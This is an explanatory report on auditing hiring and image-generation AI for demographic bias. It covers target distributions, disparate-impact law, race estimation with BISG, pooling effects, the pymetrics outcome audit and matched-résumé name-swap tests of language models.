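Some people would give certain groups more than an equal share to counteract past exclusion. Zheng and colleagues do not object, but they expect the evaluator to specify which groups gain, by how much and why. Under their illustrative formula, an auditor could defend a 77% share of women only by giving each woman in the population about 3.4 times the weight of each man, and no finite weight would justify a 100% share.

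Developers can also steer a model towards a declared target. *Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) does this for images of people at work, using equal shares, a moderate skew and an extreme skew used only as a stress test. A language model proposes the demographic groups and gives proportions with sources. If it has too little information, the system defaults to equal shares across skin tones, which is also a choice of target.

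An auditor who sets no target can still report each group's share, for example that 99.9% of the housekeepers Gemini 2.5 invented were Hispanic. The auditor can also examine how the characters are portrayed, which matters even when the shares look right. *Equalized Generative Treatment* (2026) shows that a model can get group proportions exactly right and still reproduce one group much less accurately than another. But without a target, the auditor cannot call a share of 60% too high or too low. Rewarding variety would implicitly set a target of equal shares, because that is the most varied distribution.

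For a general-purpose model, the most useful report would probably show the shares for each occupation beside both the workforce and population figures. Auditors should call a gap unfair only for uses where someone has defended one of those figures as the target.

### The Gemini images

In February 2024, three weeks after Google launched an image generator in its Gemini app, users found that it was producing Black Vikings and Asian Nazis. Google paused the tool's generation of images of people after critics, including Elon Musk, called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people. Someone who asks for football players, for example, may not want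 them all to be of one ethnicity. The tuning had failed to allow for prompts that "should clearly not show a range".

German soldiers in 1943 were a real population, so the right standard for a picture of one was how accurately it reflected that population. The mistake was applying the same target to every prompt. This doesn't mean that a varied group of football players is wrong.

President Trump addressed the issue in July 2025 in Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). In it he objects to "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and directs federal agencies to buy only language models that prioritise historical accuracy. The order does not bind private buyers, and historical accuracy does not apply to a story about an invented chief executive. However, the order also bars developers from building ideological judgments into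 a model unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. That could affect a developer that tunes such stories towards equal shares of each group without disclosing it.

### When invented people can affect real applicants

No one is rejected when a person reads a story for pleasure. If every housekeeper in such stories is Hispanic, the stories reinforce a stereotype, which is a representational harm. Van der Linden and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who do not see themselves in an occupation are less likely to think it attainable. That harm may be serious, but disparate-impact law does not cover it.

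Job and housing advertisements are different, because an employer or landlord chooses the picture and real people decide whether to apply. Title VII and the Fair Housing Act prohibit advertisements that indicate a preference based on race, sex or certain other traits, with a narrow exception for some jobs. A claim under either law's advertising rule does not require selection rates. For housing, courts ask how an ordinary reader would understand the advertisement. In *Ragin v. New York Times* (1991), a federal appeals court let a lawsuit proceed over years of housing advertisements in which almost all the models were white. A landlord who illustrated dozens of listings with a generator that produced only white tenants could face a similar complaint.

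A disparate-impact claim would need evidence that the picture changed who applied. As Zheng and colleagues point out, showing harm requires an account of exposure, mechanism and magnitude. An employer could provide that account by randomly assigning viewers to one of two illustrations. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women see each one. After seeing a picture of men only, 400 men and 240 women apply. After seeing a mixed group, 400 men and 360 women apply. The ratio of women's application rate to men's rises from 0.60 to 0.90, and the employer has found an alternative that costs almost nothing. Random assignment matters because the advertising platform's delivery system also influences who sees each version.

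Even then, a court might not treat the ratio of 0.60 as adverse impact, because the Uniform Guidelines do not cover recruitment. The evidence would be stronger if the employer also hired fewer women as a result.

Companies use invented people to simulate hiring and produce synthetic data, so these people can also indirectly affect real applicants. The white share of Mistral-medium's invented US biologists was 84 percentage points below the real share. A vendor that tested its screening software on that set would learn very little about how the software treats white biologists. Matching the workforce would not be ideal for this test either, because some groups would be too small to compare. The vendor would do better with equal numbers from each group, even though no real applicant pool looks like that.

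## Measuring selection rates among real applicants

An outcome audit compares selection rates among the people a deployed system has assessed, so it can detect disparities that arise from real differences between applicants, such as career breaks. The auditor needs to know who applied, what the system did with each application, and each applicant's race and sex. Usually only the employer or its vendor has the applications and the system's decisions, and often nobody has data on race and sex.

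### Choosing the job, the stage and the pool

The auditor starts with one job at one employer. Under the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the Uniform Guidelines, an employer first calculates selection rates for the whole process, from application to hire, and normally examines the separate steps only if the whole process shows adverse impact. An auditor of a language model should examine the model's step even if the whole process shows none. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court let Black employees challenge a written exam that had blocked their promotion, even though the employer ultimately promoted a larger share of Black candidates than of white ones.

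The applicant pool is everyone who applied and did not withdraw. If a woman abandons an automated interview, the EEOC no longer counts her as an applicant. The auditor should still record withdrawals by group, because selection rates among those who finish the interview will not show whether it drives women away.

### Finding out who belongs to which group

The best way to collect demographic data is to ask applicants on a form that neither the model nor the recruiter sees. But many people leave the form blank, and some organisations are not allowed to ask. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026) note in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* that American lenders generally may not collect race or ethnicity except for mortgages. Federal workforce reports cannot fill the gap for employers because they cover employees, not applicants, and in July the EEOC (2026) proposed ending them.

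Auditors who don't have applicants' race on record often estimate it from surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). For each racial group, the auditor multiplies two census figures: the share of people with the applicant's surname who belong to the group, and the share of the group's national population who live in the applicant's area. Dividing each product by the sum of the products gives the probability that the applicant belongs to that group.

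Suppose 40% of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60% are white. The applicant lives in an area where 3 in every 10,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 10,000 white Americans live. Multiplying each surname percentage by the matching area rate gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the applicant has a 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6) = 67% chance of being Black.

The simplest way to use these probabilities is to put everyone in their likeliest group, but this mixes the groups together. Suppose an employer interviews 60% of white applicants and 42% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.70. If 30% of the people the auditor classes as Black are really white, and 10% of those classed as white are really Black, the measured rates are

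- "Black": 0.7 × 42% + 0.3 × 60% = 47.4%;
- "white": 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 42% = 58.2%.

The measured selection-rate ratio is 0.81, so the employer passes the four-fifths rule. *ℓBISG* (2026) proves that within any one area, misclassifying applicants' race always shrinks the measured gap in proportion to the total misclassification rate, as long as names don't affect outcomes among people of the same race.

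The auditor can instead split each person between groups, counting the applicant above as 0.67 of a Black applicant and 0.33 of a white one. In Florida voter records, this cut the average error in estimates of the population's racial make-up from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0. Estimates of gaps between groups can still be badly wrong. *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. The share of voters registered as Democrats differed by 54.6 percentage points between Black and white voters, but the method estimated a gap of 24.1.

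Weighting fails here because it assumes that Black and white people who share a surname and an area have the same outcomes on average. If a screen rejects more Black applicants than white applicants with the same surname and area, weighting attributes some of those rejections to white people. McCartan and colleagues instead assume that surname makes no difference to the outcome among people of the same race in the same area. Their method estimated the gap at 48.5 points.

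The better assumption depends on what information the screener receives. If a manager or model never receives names, surname probably has no direct effect, and the newer method is reasonable. If an algorithm uses only information that the auditor has also built into the race estimate, weighting works. A language model that reads a full résumé, including the name, fits neither case well, because the name and hundreds of other details may affect the score. Removing names before scoring therefore makes the system easier to audit.

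Estimating race can also exaggerate a gap. Xin and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which estimated race produced larger disparities than self-reported race. One likely reason is that the method assigns people a higher probability of being Black when they live in heavily Black neighbourhoods. If those neighbourhoods are also poorer, the people it classes as Black will have lower incomes than Black applicants as a whole, and lenders will reject them more often. Federal regulators relied on such estimates in car-loan cases from 2013 to 2016, beginning with Ally Bank, and critics disputed whether the estimates were reliable enough.

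Race is harder to estimate for people in smaller groups. The census tends to undercount minorities, and its surname files omit many of their rarer names, according to *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved* (2024). The broad category "Asian" also combines people of Chinese, Indian and Filipino descent, whose surnames, incomes and locations differ. An auditor who has to estimate race should report the ratio from more than one estimation method, and check the estimates against any applicants who stated their race.

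### Rates, chance and small groups

Once each applicant has a group, the auditor can calculate the impact ratios. When numbers are small, a single hire can change the result. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants and 3 of 20 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.75. If the employer had hired one more Black applicant in place of a white one, the Black rate would have been higher (20% against 18.75%), so the EEOC would not infer adverse impact from these figures alone.

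A confidence interval shows the same problem. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is approximately

√((1 − 0.15)/3 + (1 − 0.20)/16) ≈ 0.58,

where 0.15 and 0.20 are the selection rates and 3 and 16 are the numbers hired. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 0.24 to 2.3. These hires are compatible with severe discrimination against either group.

When numbers are small, the EEOC's Guidelines suggest collecting results over a longer period or using evidence from other places that used the same procedure in the same way. Employers need not calculate ratios for groups that make up less than 2% of the relevant workforce, labour force or applicants, but they must still keep records on those groups.

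The EEOC also does not require employers to compare combinations of race and sex, because it reasons that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex is unlikely to have one on a subgroup. But suppose 100 people from each subgroup apply, and the employer interviews 60 white men, 40 white women, 40 Black men and 60 Black women. The selection rate is 50% for each race and each sex, yet the impact ratio for white women and Black men is 0.67. Auditors should make these comparisons but treat them with more caution, because the subgroups are smaller and the lowest of eight ratios is more likely to be low by chance than the lower of two.

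### Why pooling jobs misleads

Combining data from several jobs gives the auditor a larger sample, but it can hide or even reverse a disparity. Suppose a vendor's software screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job.

| | White applicants who advance | Black applicants who advance | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 45 of 100 (45%) | 150 of 300 (50%) | 0.90 for white applicants |
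| Finance | 90 of 300 (30%) | 15 of 100 (15%) | 0.50 for Black applicants |
| Pooled | 135 of 400 (33.8%) | 165 of 400 (41.3%) | 0.82 for white applicants |

Black applicants for the finance job advance at half the rate of white applicants, a gap of almost three standard errors. Pooling the jobs hides this gap because most of the Black applicants applied for the warehouse job, where the software advances a larger share of applicants of both races. The pooled figures therefore pass the four-fifths rule and make white applicants look like the disadvantaged group.

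Pooling can also create a gap when neither job has one. If the software advanced 50% of applicants of each race for the warehouse and 20% of each race for finance, the pooled rates would be 27.5% for white applicants and 42.5% for Black applicants, a ratio of 0.65.

An auditor who wants one figure for all jobs can instead add up the shortfalls. If Black applicants in finance had advanced at the white rate of 30%, 30 would have advanced rather than 15. The warehouse results do not cancel this shortfall of 15 people.

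### Four million applications screened by pymetrics

The largest independent outcome audit of a hiring vendor, *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), found this problem in practice. It used records from pymetrics covering 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics provided the data but could not veto the findings.

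The software used classifiers, not generative models. Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff in the role from random people in its database. The classifier scored each applicant from 0 to 1, and the researchers treated scores above 0.5 as a recommendation. On average, the classifiers did not recommend 41.8% of applications.

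Across all positions combined, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from Black people. The lowest impact ratio was about 0.90, so no group failed the four-fifths rule. Earlier research by pymetrics staff, which also pooled the data, reached the same conclusion.

Bommasani and colleagues then examined each position separately. They counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.80 and the difference was statistically significant. Testing hundreds of positions will produce some significant differences by chance, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among flagged positions to 5%. The models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 82 (10.62%) of the 772 positions with enough data to test. Without the correction, the figure would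 have been 136 (17.6%).

The affected positions attracted many applicants, so the share of people and applications affected was larger:

| | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|
| Tested positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.62% | 5.32% |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 25.87% | 14.74% |
| The group's applicants who applied to at least one of them | 30.70% | 18.53% |

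The second and third rows are easy to confuse. The research team's summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), gives 26% as the share of Black applicants affected, but in the paper it is a share of applications. Many applicants to these positions received a recommendation, so neither row counts people whom the software rejected because of race. The shortfall in recommendations is a better measure of the scale. If the software had recommended every group for the affected positions at the rate of the most selected group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have received a recommendation.

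Disparities by sex were much rarer, with adverse impact on women in 17 positions and on men in one. Racial disparities remained when race and sex were combined. The models had an adverse impact on Black women in 8.48% of the positions tested for them, and on Black men in 9.67%.

About 62% of applicants did not identify themselves as Asian, Black, Hispanic or white, and the researchers had no names from which to estimate race. They expect the true adverse impact to be larger than they measured. They are probably right about the number of people affected, since many positions had too little data to test. The percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower than measured, because employers that let pymetrics collect demographic data may differ from those that did not.

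Bommasani and colleagues could observe the software's recommendations but not employers' decisions. They expect employers to reject most applicants the software does not recommend, because each position drew an average of 2,404 applications. Their results do not apply directly to language models that read résumés, but a vendor that sells one such model to many employers as a screening tool can also produce a pooled average that hides disparities at individual employers. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the guidance on New York City's audit law appears to allow such pooling.

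The result is more troubling because the company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. One possible explanation is that the people it tested a model on differed from those who later applied. Even when a model does well in testing before launch, it is therefore still necessary to check what happens to real applicants.

### Rejection by every employer

Because the data linked each person's applications across employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also measure how often someone failed every screen. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. As a rough comparison, if each screen independently rejected 41.8% of people, about 3% would fail all four. Among people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% failed every screen, but that is only about 21 of 522 people.

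Rejections are correlated for two main reasons. The company reused a person's game results for 330 days, so a weak performance could count against them in many applications. It also used 42 of its models at more than one employer. In a simulation with 939 applicants and 495 models, every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But applicants who applied only for the kinds of jobs that similar people had applied for would need about 25 applications to reduce their chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

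The researchers argue that this pattern is distinctive to algorithmic screening, because they found no excess of repeated rejections in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American companies. The comparison is weakened by the experiment's design, which made the applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants vary, and someone poorly suited to one job may be poorly suited to similar ones. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how good the applicants were. Even so, an audit of one employer cannot detect this kind of harm, and employers that use the same language model with similar prompts might produce it too.

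### Showing that the score predicts performance

When the impact ratio is low, the next step is to check whether the score predicts how well people do the job. Under the Guidelines, an employer can show this with data linking scores to important parts of job performance, or with evidence that the test either samples the work itself or measures a trait the job requires.

With a language model, the employer could use its current prompt and model version to score the original applications of people it hired two years ago, then compare the scores with their later performance. The results would cover only people the employer hired, and supervisors' ratings may themselves be biased. Agreement with past recruiters would be even weaker evidence, because it shows only that the model selects the people they would have selected. Classifiers like those of pymetrics, which look for resemblance to current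 staff, have the same weakness.

The evidence also has to match how the employer uses the score. Evidence that people who score below 4 out of 10 usually do badly supports rejecting them, but not ranking a 9 above an 8. The Guidelines call for standardised scoring, which would be hard to claim for a model whose shortlist changes when someone replaces line breaks with spaces.

The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion says that these validation requirements "radically deviate" from what Title VII demands, according to Mondaq. But Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would remain liable for disparate impact even without the Guidelines. They would therefore still need some justification.

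### Searching for a less discriminatory alternative

Even if a screen is valid, another may work as well with a smaller disparity. An employer that screens with a language model can look for one by changing the model, the prompt or the cut-off and running each version on the same past applications.

The best published comparison of models comes from Eightfold, which sells hiring software and so has a commercial interest in the result. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares the company's product, Match Score, with nine general-purpose language models on about 10,000 real candidate-job pairs from 2023 and 2024. The researchers, who all work for Eightfold, removed names and other personal details from the résumés, had each model score the candidate's fit, and counted scores at or above that model's median as selected.

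Match Score had better impact ratios than the language models and predicted success more accurately. Its lowest impact ratio for any racial group was 0.957, while the language models' lowest ratios ranged from 0.640 to 0.809. For combinations of race and sex, Match Score's lowest ratio was 0.906 and the best language model's was 0.773. Match Score had an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one, compared with 74% to 77% for the language models.

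There are several reasons to discount Match Score's lead:

- Anzenberg and colleagues pooled candidates across industries and roles, so some of the gaps may come from who applied for which jobs.
- "Success" meant an interview, an offer or a hire, not good performance. If recruiters saw Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, its accuracy would look better than it was.
- Eightfold had trained Match Score on hiring data, while the language models received one general prompt and no examples.
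- The lowest ratio often belonged to a small group. GPT-4o's was 0.774 for Native Americans, with a margin of error of 0.071, while its ratio for Black candidates was 0.860.

The differences between the language models are more useful to an employer, because Eightfold had less reason to favour one of them over another. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini were equally accurate at 76%, but their lowest racial impact ratios were 0.640 and 0.786 respectively. An employer using o3-mini might therefore have found a less discriminatory alternative by switching to o4-mini. Running all nine language models would have cost under $100 per thousand applications, so a company could hardly argue that the comparison was too expensive. These models are now old, and an employer would have to repeat the comparison with current ones on its own applicants, separately for each job.

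Changing the prompt may also help. For example, the employer can remove an instruction to favour "steady career progression", then check whether the gap narrows and the scores still predict performance.

Changing the cut-off is even simpler. Suppose 30 of 100 white applicants and 18 of 100 Black applicants score 8 or more, a ratio of 0.60. Lowering the cut-off to 6 would pass 60 white and 51 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.85. If people who score 6 or 7 do the job as well as those who score higher, the employer can interview everyone who scores 6 or more and use the interviews to choose between them. This would add 63 interviews. The employer must still apply the same cut-off to everyone.

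An employer that tries forty combinations of model, prompt and cut-off will probably find one that looks fair on that sample by luck. It should set aside some applications before the search and use them to test the combination it chooses. Bommasani and colleagues could not run such a search for pymetrics because they did not know which other models the company could have built, so their study does not establish whether a less discriminatory alternative existed.

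### When the vendor updates the model

If a vendor replaces its model midyear, the employer has used two selection procedures, and combining their results causes the same problem as combining two jobs. Suppose the old version advances 150 of 300 men and 147 of 300 women through September, and the new version advances 50 of 100 men and 33 of 100 women from then through December. The impact ratio is 0.90 for the whole year but 0.66 for the version now in use, where the gap between men's and women's selection rates is about 2.4 standard errors.

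The auditor should therefore calculate separate rates for each version, which is possible only if the employer has logged which version produced each score. The same applies to each new prompt or cut-off. Evidence that the old version predicted job performance may not apply to the new one, so the employer has to check that again.

Running both versions on the same stored applications before the switch and comparing the selection rates is quicker than waiting for enough new applicants, which could take months. The vendor has to keep the old version running for long enough, which an employer can require in its contract. The original scores are also worth keeping, since a language model may not give the same application the same score twice. Rescoring can be incomplete even with conventional models. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to rescore 1,000 past applicants and got results for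 only 939, because the company had changed its systems in the meantime.

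## Testing hiring models with matched résumés

Selection rates among real applicants can show that a hiring model advances fewer women than men, but not whether the cause was the applicants' sex or something else in their résumés. In a matched-profile test, also called a correspondence audit, the researcher submits applications that are identical except for a cue such as the name, so any systematic difference in the results must come from that cue. Anyone who can query a model can run the test without an employer's records, and much of the published evidence on language models in hiring comes from such tests.

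### From job advertisements to language models

In the best-known field experiment, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés. Some had names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, and others had names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal. Employers called back about 9.7% of the applicants with white names and 6.5% of those with Black names, an impact ratio of 0.67. A later experiment with about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies found a gap of 1.6 percentage points.

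The same test on a language model has four steps:

1. Take a job posting and write a candidate profile for it.
2. Copy the profile and change only the name, so that one copy suggests a Black candidate and the other a white candidate.
3. Give the model each copy separately, with the same posting and instructions, and record whether it advances the candidate.
4. Count the pairs in which only one of the two candidates advances.

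A model is easier to test than an employer in one respect. A recruiter who received the same résumé under two names would become suspicious, so field researchers have to vary other details too. A model that assesses each copy in a separate request can't compare them, so the name can be the only difference.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

The largest test of this design is Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), which covered 14 models from eight developers. The researchers built four pairs of profiles for each of 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex. The researchers set each model's randomness to zero and prompted it to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone screen.

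GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, seven favoured Black names by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Two more favoured them by about 0.4 points, but those gaps were not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The remaining four showed no significant gap.

The figure for GPT-3.5 comes entirely from the split pairs, in which one candidate advanced and the other did not. In 953 pairs only the white candidate advanced, and in 443 only the Black candidate did. The model treated both candidates alike in the other 22,628 pairs, which therefore cancel out:

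(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 510 / 24,024 ≈ 2.12%.

McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain such a result. If names made no difference on average, each split pair would be equally likely to favour either candidate, like the toss of a fair coin. In 1,396 tosses, the expected number of heads is 698, with a standard deviation of about 19. The 953 pairs that favoured the white candidate are almost 14 standard deviations above that. The usual formula, where b and c are the two counts of split pairs, is

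χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. With the same selection rates in two unrelated groups of 24,024 people, the gap would have been only about 8 standard errors. Because four pairs share each posting and may not be independent, Gao and colleagues also resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points for the gap.

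To convert a gap into an impact ratio, an auditor also needs the share of candidates who advance. GPT-3.5 advanced 91%. If that is the average of the two groups' rates, the model advanced about 92.1% of white candidates and 89.9% of Black candidates, a ratio of 0.98. The table gives the same calculation for some of the other models.

| Model | Candidates advanced | Only the white candidate advanced | Only the Black candidate advanced | Gap in points | Impact ratio |
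|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for white names | 0.98 for Black names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.93 for white names |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for Black names | 0.98 for white names |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.98 for white names |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | 871 | 904 | 0.14 (not significant) | 1.00 |

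None of the 14 models comes close to failing the four-fifths rule on race. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap is larger than the 1.6 points in the field experiment with large companies, but comparing gaps in percentage points can mislead. In Boston and Chicago, a gap of 3.2 points meant that Black applicants got a third fewer callbacks, because callbacks were rare. GPT-3.5 accepted 91% of applicants, so its gap is small relative to its acceptance rate, but it rejected Black candidates about a quarter more often than white ones. No employer would pay for a screen that lenient, and the test doesn't measure how large the gap would be with a stricter one.

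The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, and ten of the twelve other models favoured women. The largest gap, 5.80 points, came from Claude 3 Haiku, an early 2024 model that advanced only 25% of candidates. It advanced about 22.1% of men and 27.9% of women, an impact ratio of 0.79, which narrowly fails the four-fifths rule. The study's ratios need some caution because GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of candidates in the race test and 45% in the sex test, and Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

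Title VII protects white and male applicants too, so an employer could not defend a model that favours Black or female names by pointing to older models that did the opposite.

### Other results, earlier and later

In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues used real applications instead of invented profiles. They used a public records request to obtain the files, including résumés and recorded interviews, of 801 applicants for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district. They made eight versions of each file, one for each combination of four racial groups and two sexes, by changing names, titles and pronouns. They also replaced each applicant's college with one chosen at random from three large Texas universities, in case the real one hinted at race or sex. Eight models available in early 2024 then rated every version from 1 to 5.

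The models rated women moderately higher than men, and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates moderately higher than white ones. The pattern persisted in GPT-3.5 when the researchers reworded the prompts, when they used résumés alone, and when they replaced the Texas district's name with that of a mostly white district in West Virginia.

Wilson and Caliskan found the opposite when they tested résumé ranking: white names ranked ahead in 85.1% of the race tests. Each test covered one model and one occupation, so this figure is not the rate at which the models selected white candidates. White men's names ranked ahead of Black men's names in every test that compared the two. To reflect the American population, the researchers chose white names that appear about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black men's names. Some of the gap may therefore come from how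 familiar a name is, although the effect on applicants with those Black men's names would be the same.

The newest tests have mostly found little overall effect of names. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, gave four recent open-weight (downloadable) models 210 résumés for jobs in India. They compared surnames associated with Scheduled Castes and Tribes, which the Indian constitution protects, with other surnames, and found no significant overall difference in scores or shortlisting. Some individual scores still differed sharply. One model gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78 for the same weakened résumé, although it had given both 85 for the original. Roy and colleagues picked out such cases afterwards from many comparisons, and some differences went the other way, so these cases are better evidence of erratic scoring than of caste bias. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026),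 in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found no significant name effect in any of 36 preplanned comparisons across hiring, lending and medical triage, though the format of the answer did matter.

However, gaps by sex remain. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) tested five models on Japanese résumés and found that all five gave higher average scores to résumés with women's names. The difference was significant for four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6.

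### Why the results point in different directions

Gao and colleagues suggest that models first learned a preference for white names from their training text, and that developers' later training overcorrected this preference and has since moved models towards neutrality. OpenAI's four models fit that sequence: GPT-3.5 favoured white names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black names, and the two later models showed no significant gap. But the study includes only one model from before 2024 and does not compare any model before and after the later training.

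A model's age alone also does not easily explain Gaebler and colleagues' results. They tested GPT-3.5 too, and it favoured women and racial minorities. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but their tasks also differed greatly. Gao and colleagues asked for a one-word verdict on a short structured profile for an entry-level job, while Gaebler and colleagues asked for a written summary of a real teacher's application, followed by a score. A bias found in one hiring task may therefore not carry over to another, even with the same model.

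The type of model probably also matters. Similarity models like Wilson and Caliskan's usually receive little of the training that teaches chatbots to avoid offensive or discriminatory answers. Wilson and Caliskan also selected only the top 10% of résumés, so a small difference in scores could decide who got through.

The same models can appear to favour women or men, depending on which outcome researchers measure. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, and rated her as better qualified, but recommended lower pay for her. In some models, her recommended pay was about 89 cents for each dollar of his.

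The wording of the job posting also affects the scores. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small models rate from 1 to 10 how strongly they would recommend a job to a candidate. Women scored 7.53 and men 7.11 when postings used words such as "collaborative" and "supportive", but women scored 6.72 and men 6.85 when postings used words such as "competitive" and "decisive". The study also compared postings that welcomed underrepresented candidates with postings that used phrases such as "seamless cultural fit". Black candidates scored 1.29 points higher than white candidates with the first kind and 0.09 points higher with the second. The prompts stated each candidate's sex or race explicitly, which may produce larger effects than a name would. Still, an employer that tests a model on one neutral posting could get different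 results than it would with the postings it uses.

Auditors have to compare groups with each other rather than with a résumé that has no name. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), some models scored résumés with men's and women's names below the same résumé with no name, while others scored both above it. If a model lowers the score of every named résumé equally, comparing the women's versions with the nameless one would wrongly suggest a bias against women.

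### What a name swap cannot detect

Changing only the name on a résumé tests for disparate treatment. A model that treats otherwise identical applicants alike can still have a disparate impact if it applies a preference that disadvantages one group.

Suppose a model advances 60% of applicants with an unbroken work history and 20% of those with a career gap, and never takes account of names. Of 100 men who apply, 10 have a gap, and of 100 women, 40 do. The model advances

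- men: 90 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.2 = 56;
- women: 60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.2 = 44.

The impact ratio for women is 0.79, so the employer fails the four-fifths rule. In a matched-profile test, however, "James" and "Emily" would have the same career gap and receive the same decision. The auditor would find no split pairs, no matter how many pairs they ran.

The schools listed on a résumé can also signal gender. Wilson and Caliskan note that an experimental recruiting tool at Amazon marked down graduates of all-women's colleges, a bias that became public in 2018. An audit that changed only the names on the résumés would not have revealed it.

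Gaebler and colleagues describe the matched-profile test as typically a conservative measure of disparate impact, since a model that ignores names may still respond to race or sex through other details. Their data support this reasoning about other details. When they removed names, pronouns and other obvious signs from the 801 real applications, the impact ratios hardly changed, and the remaining text still predicted applicants' race and sex fairly well. But the test is conservative only if names and other details affect selection in the same direction. A model could favour women's names and also penalise career gaps. The test would then suggest that the model helps women, even though it might select them at a lower rate than men. Removing names, normally a sensible precaution, would in that case lower women's selection rate further.

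### Language, interview answers and hobbies

*Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest example of a name test producing a different result from a comparison of real people. The researchers recorded practice job interviews with job seekers in India and the United Kingdom, replaced all names and places in the transcripts with placeholders, and had two models score 99 Indian and 95 British transcripts on a five-point scale. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian transcripts and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the British ones, depending on the quality measured. The researchers then inserted names suggesting different sexes, castes and regions into 50 of the Indian transcripts, but the names had no robust effect on the scores.

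An auditor who ran only the second test might have approved the system. Some of the gap seems related to style, because the models gave lower scores to answers with longer sentences, which Rao and colleagues say are common in Indian academic English. But the gap does not prove that the models were unfair, because the Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, while half of the British participants were 30 or older and may have had more experience to describe. After the researchers adjusted for several features of language, but not for experience, British answers still scored about 0.44 points higher for hireability. Automatic transcription may also have made more mistakes with Indian accents. Fifty transcripts are too few to rule out a small name effect, since Gao and colleagues needed thousands of pairs to detect gaps of about one point.

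Details that survive anonymisation can also affect how models judge written applications. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 40 versions of each by adding languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies associated with four ethnic groups and two sexes. One version might list Mandarin and another Tamil, for a job that required neither. Across 18 models, versions associated with Chinese and white men generally did best, and those associated with Indian and Malay candidates did worst. In one test, the models compared each version with the plain résumé, and the win rates of the best and worst groups differed by an average of 6.5 percentage points. When the researchers varied only the language, the Chinese version won most often in all four models they tested.

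An Australian study found that clues to ethnic background in résumés had almost no effect on models' scores. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) gave nine models 620 résumés with the same language line but different community work and interests. The models identified the intended ethnic background 76% of the time overall, and every time when the clues were obvious. But when they scored the same résumés for a job, any common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points out of 100.

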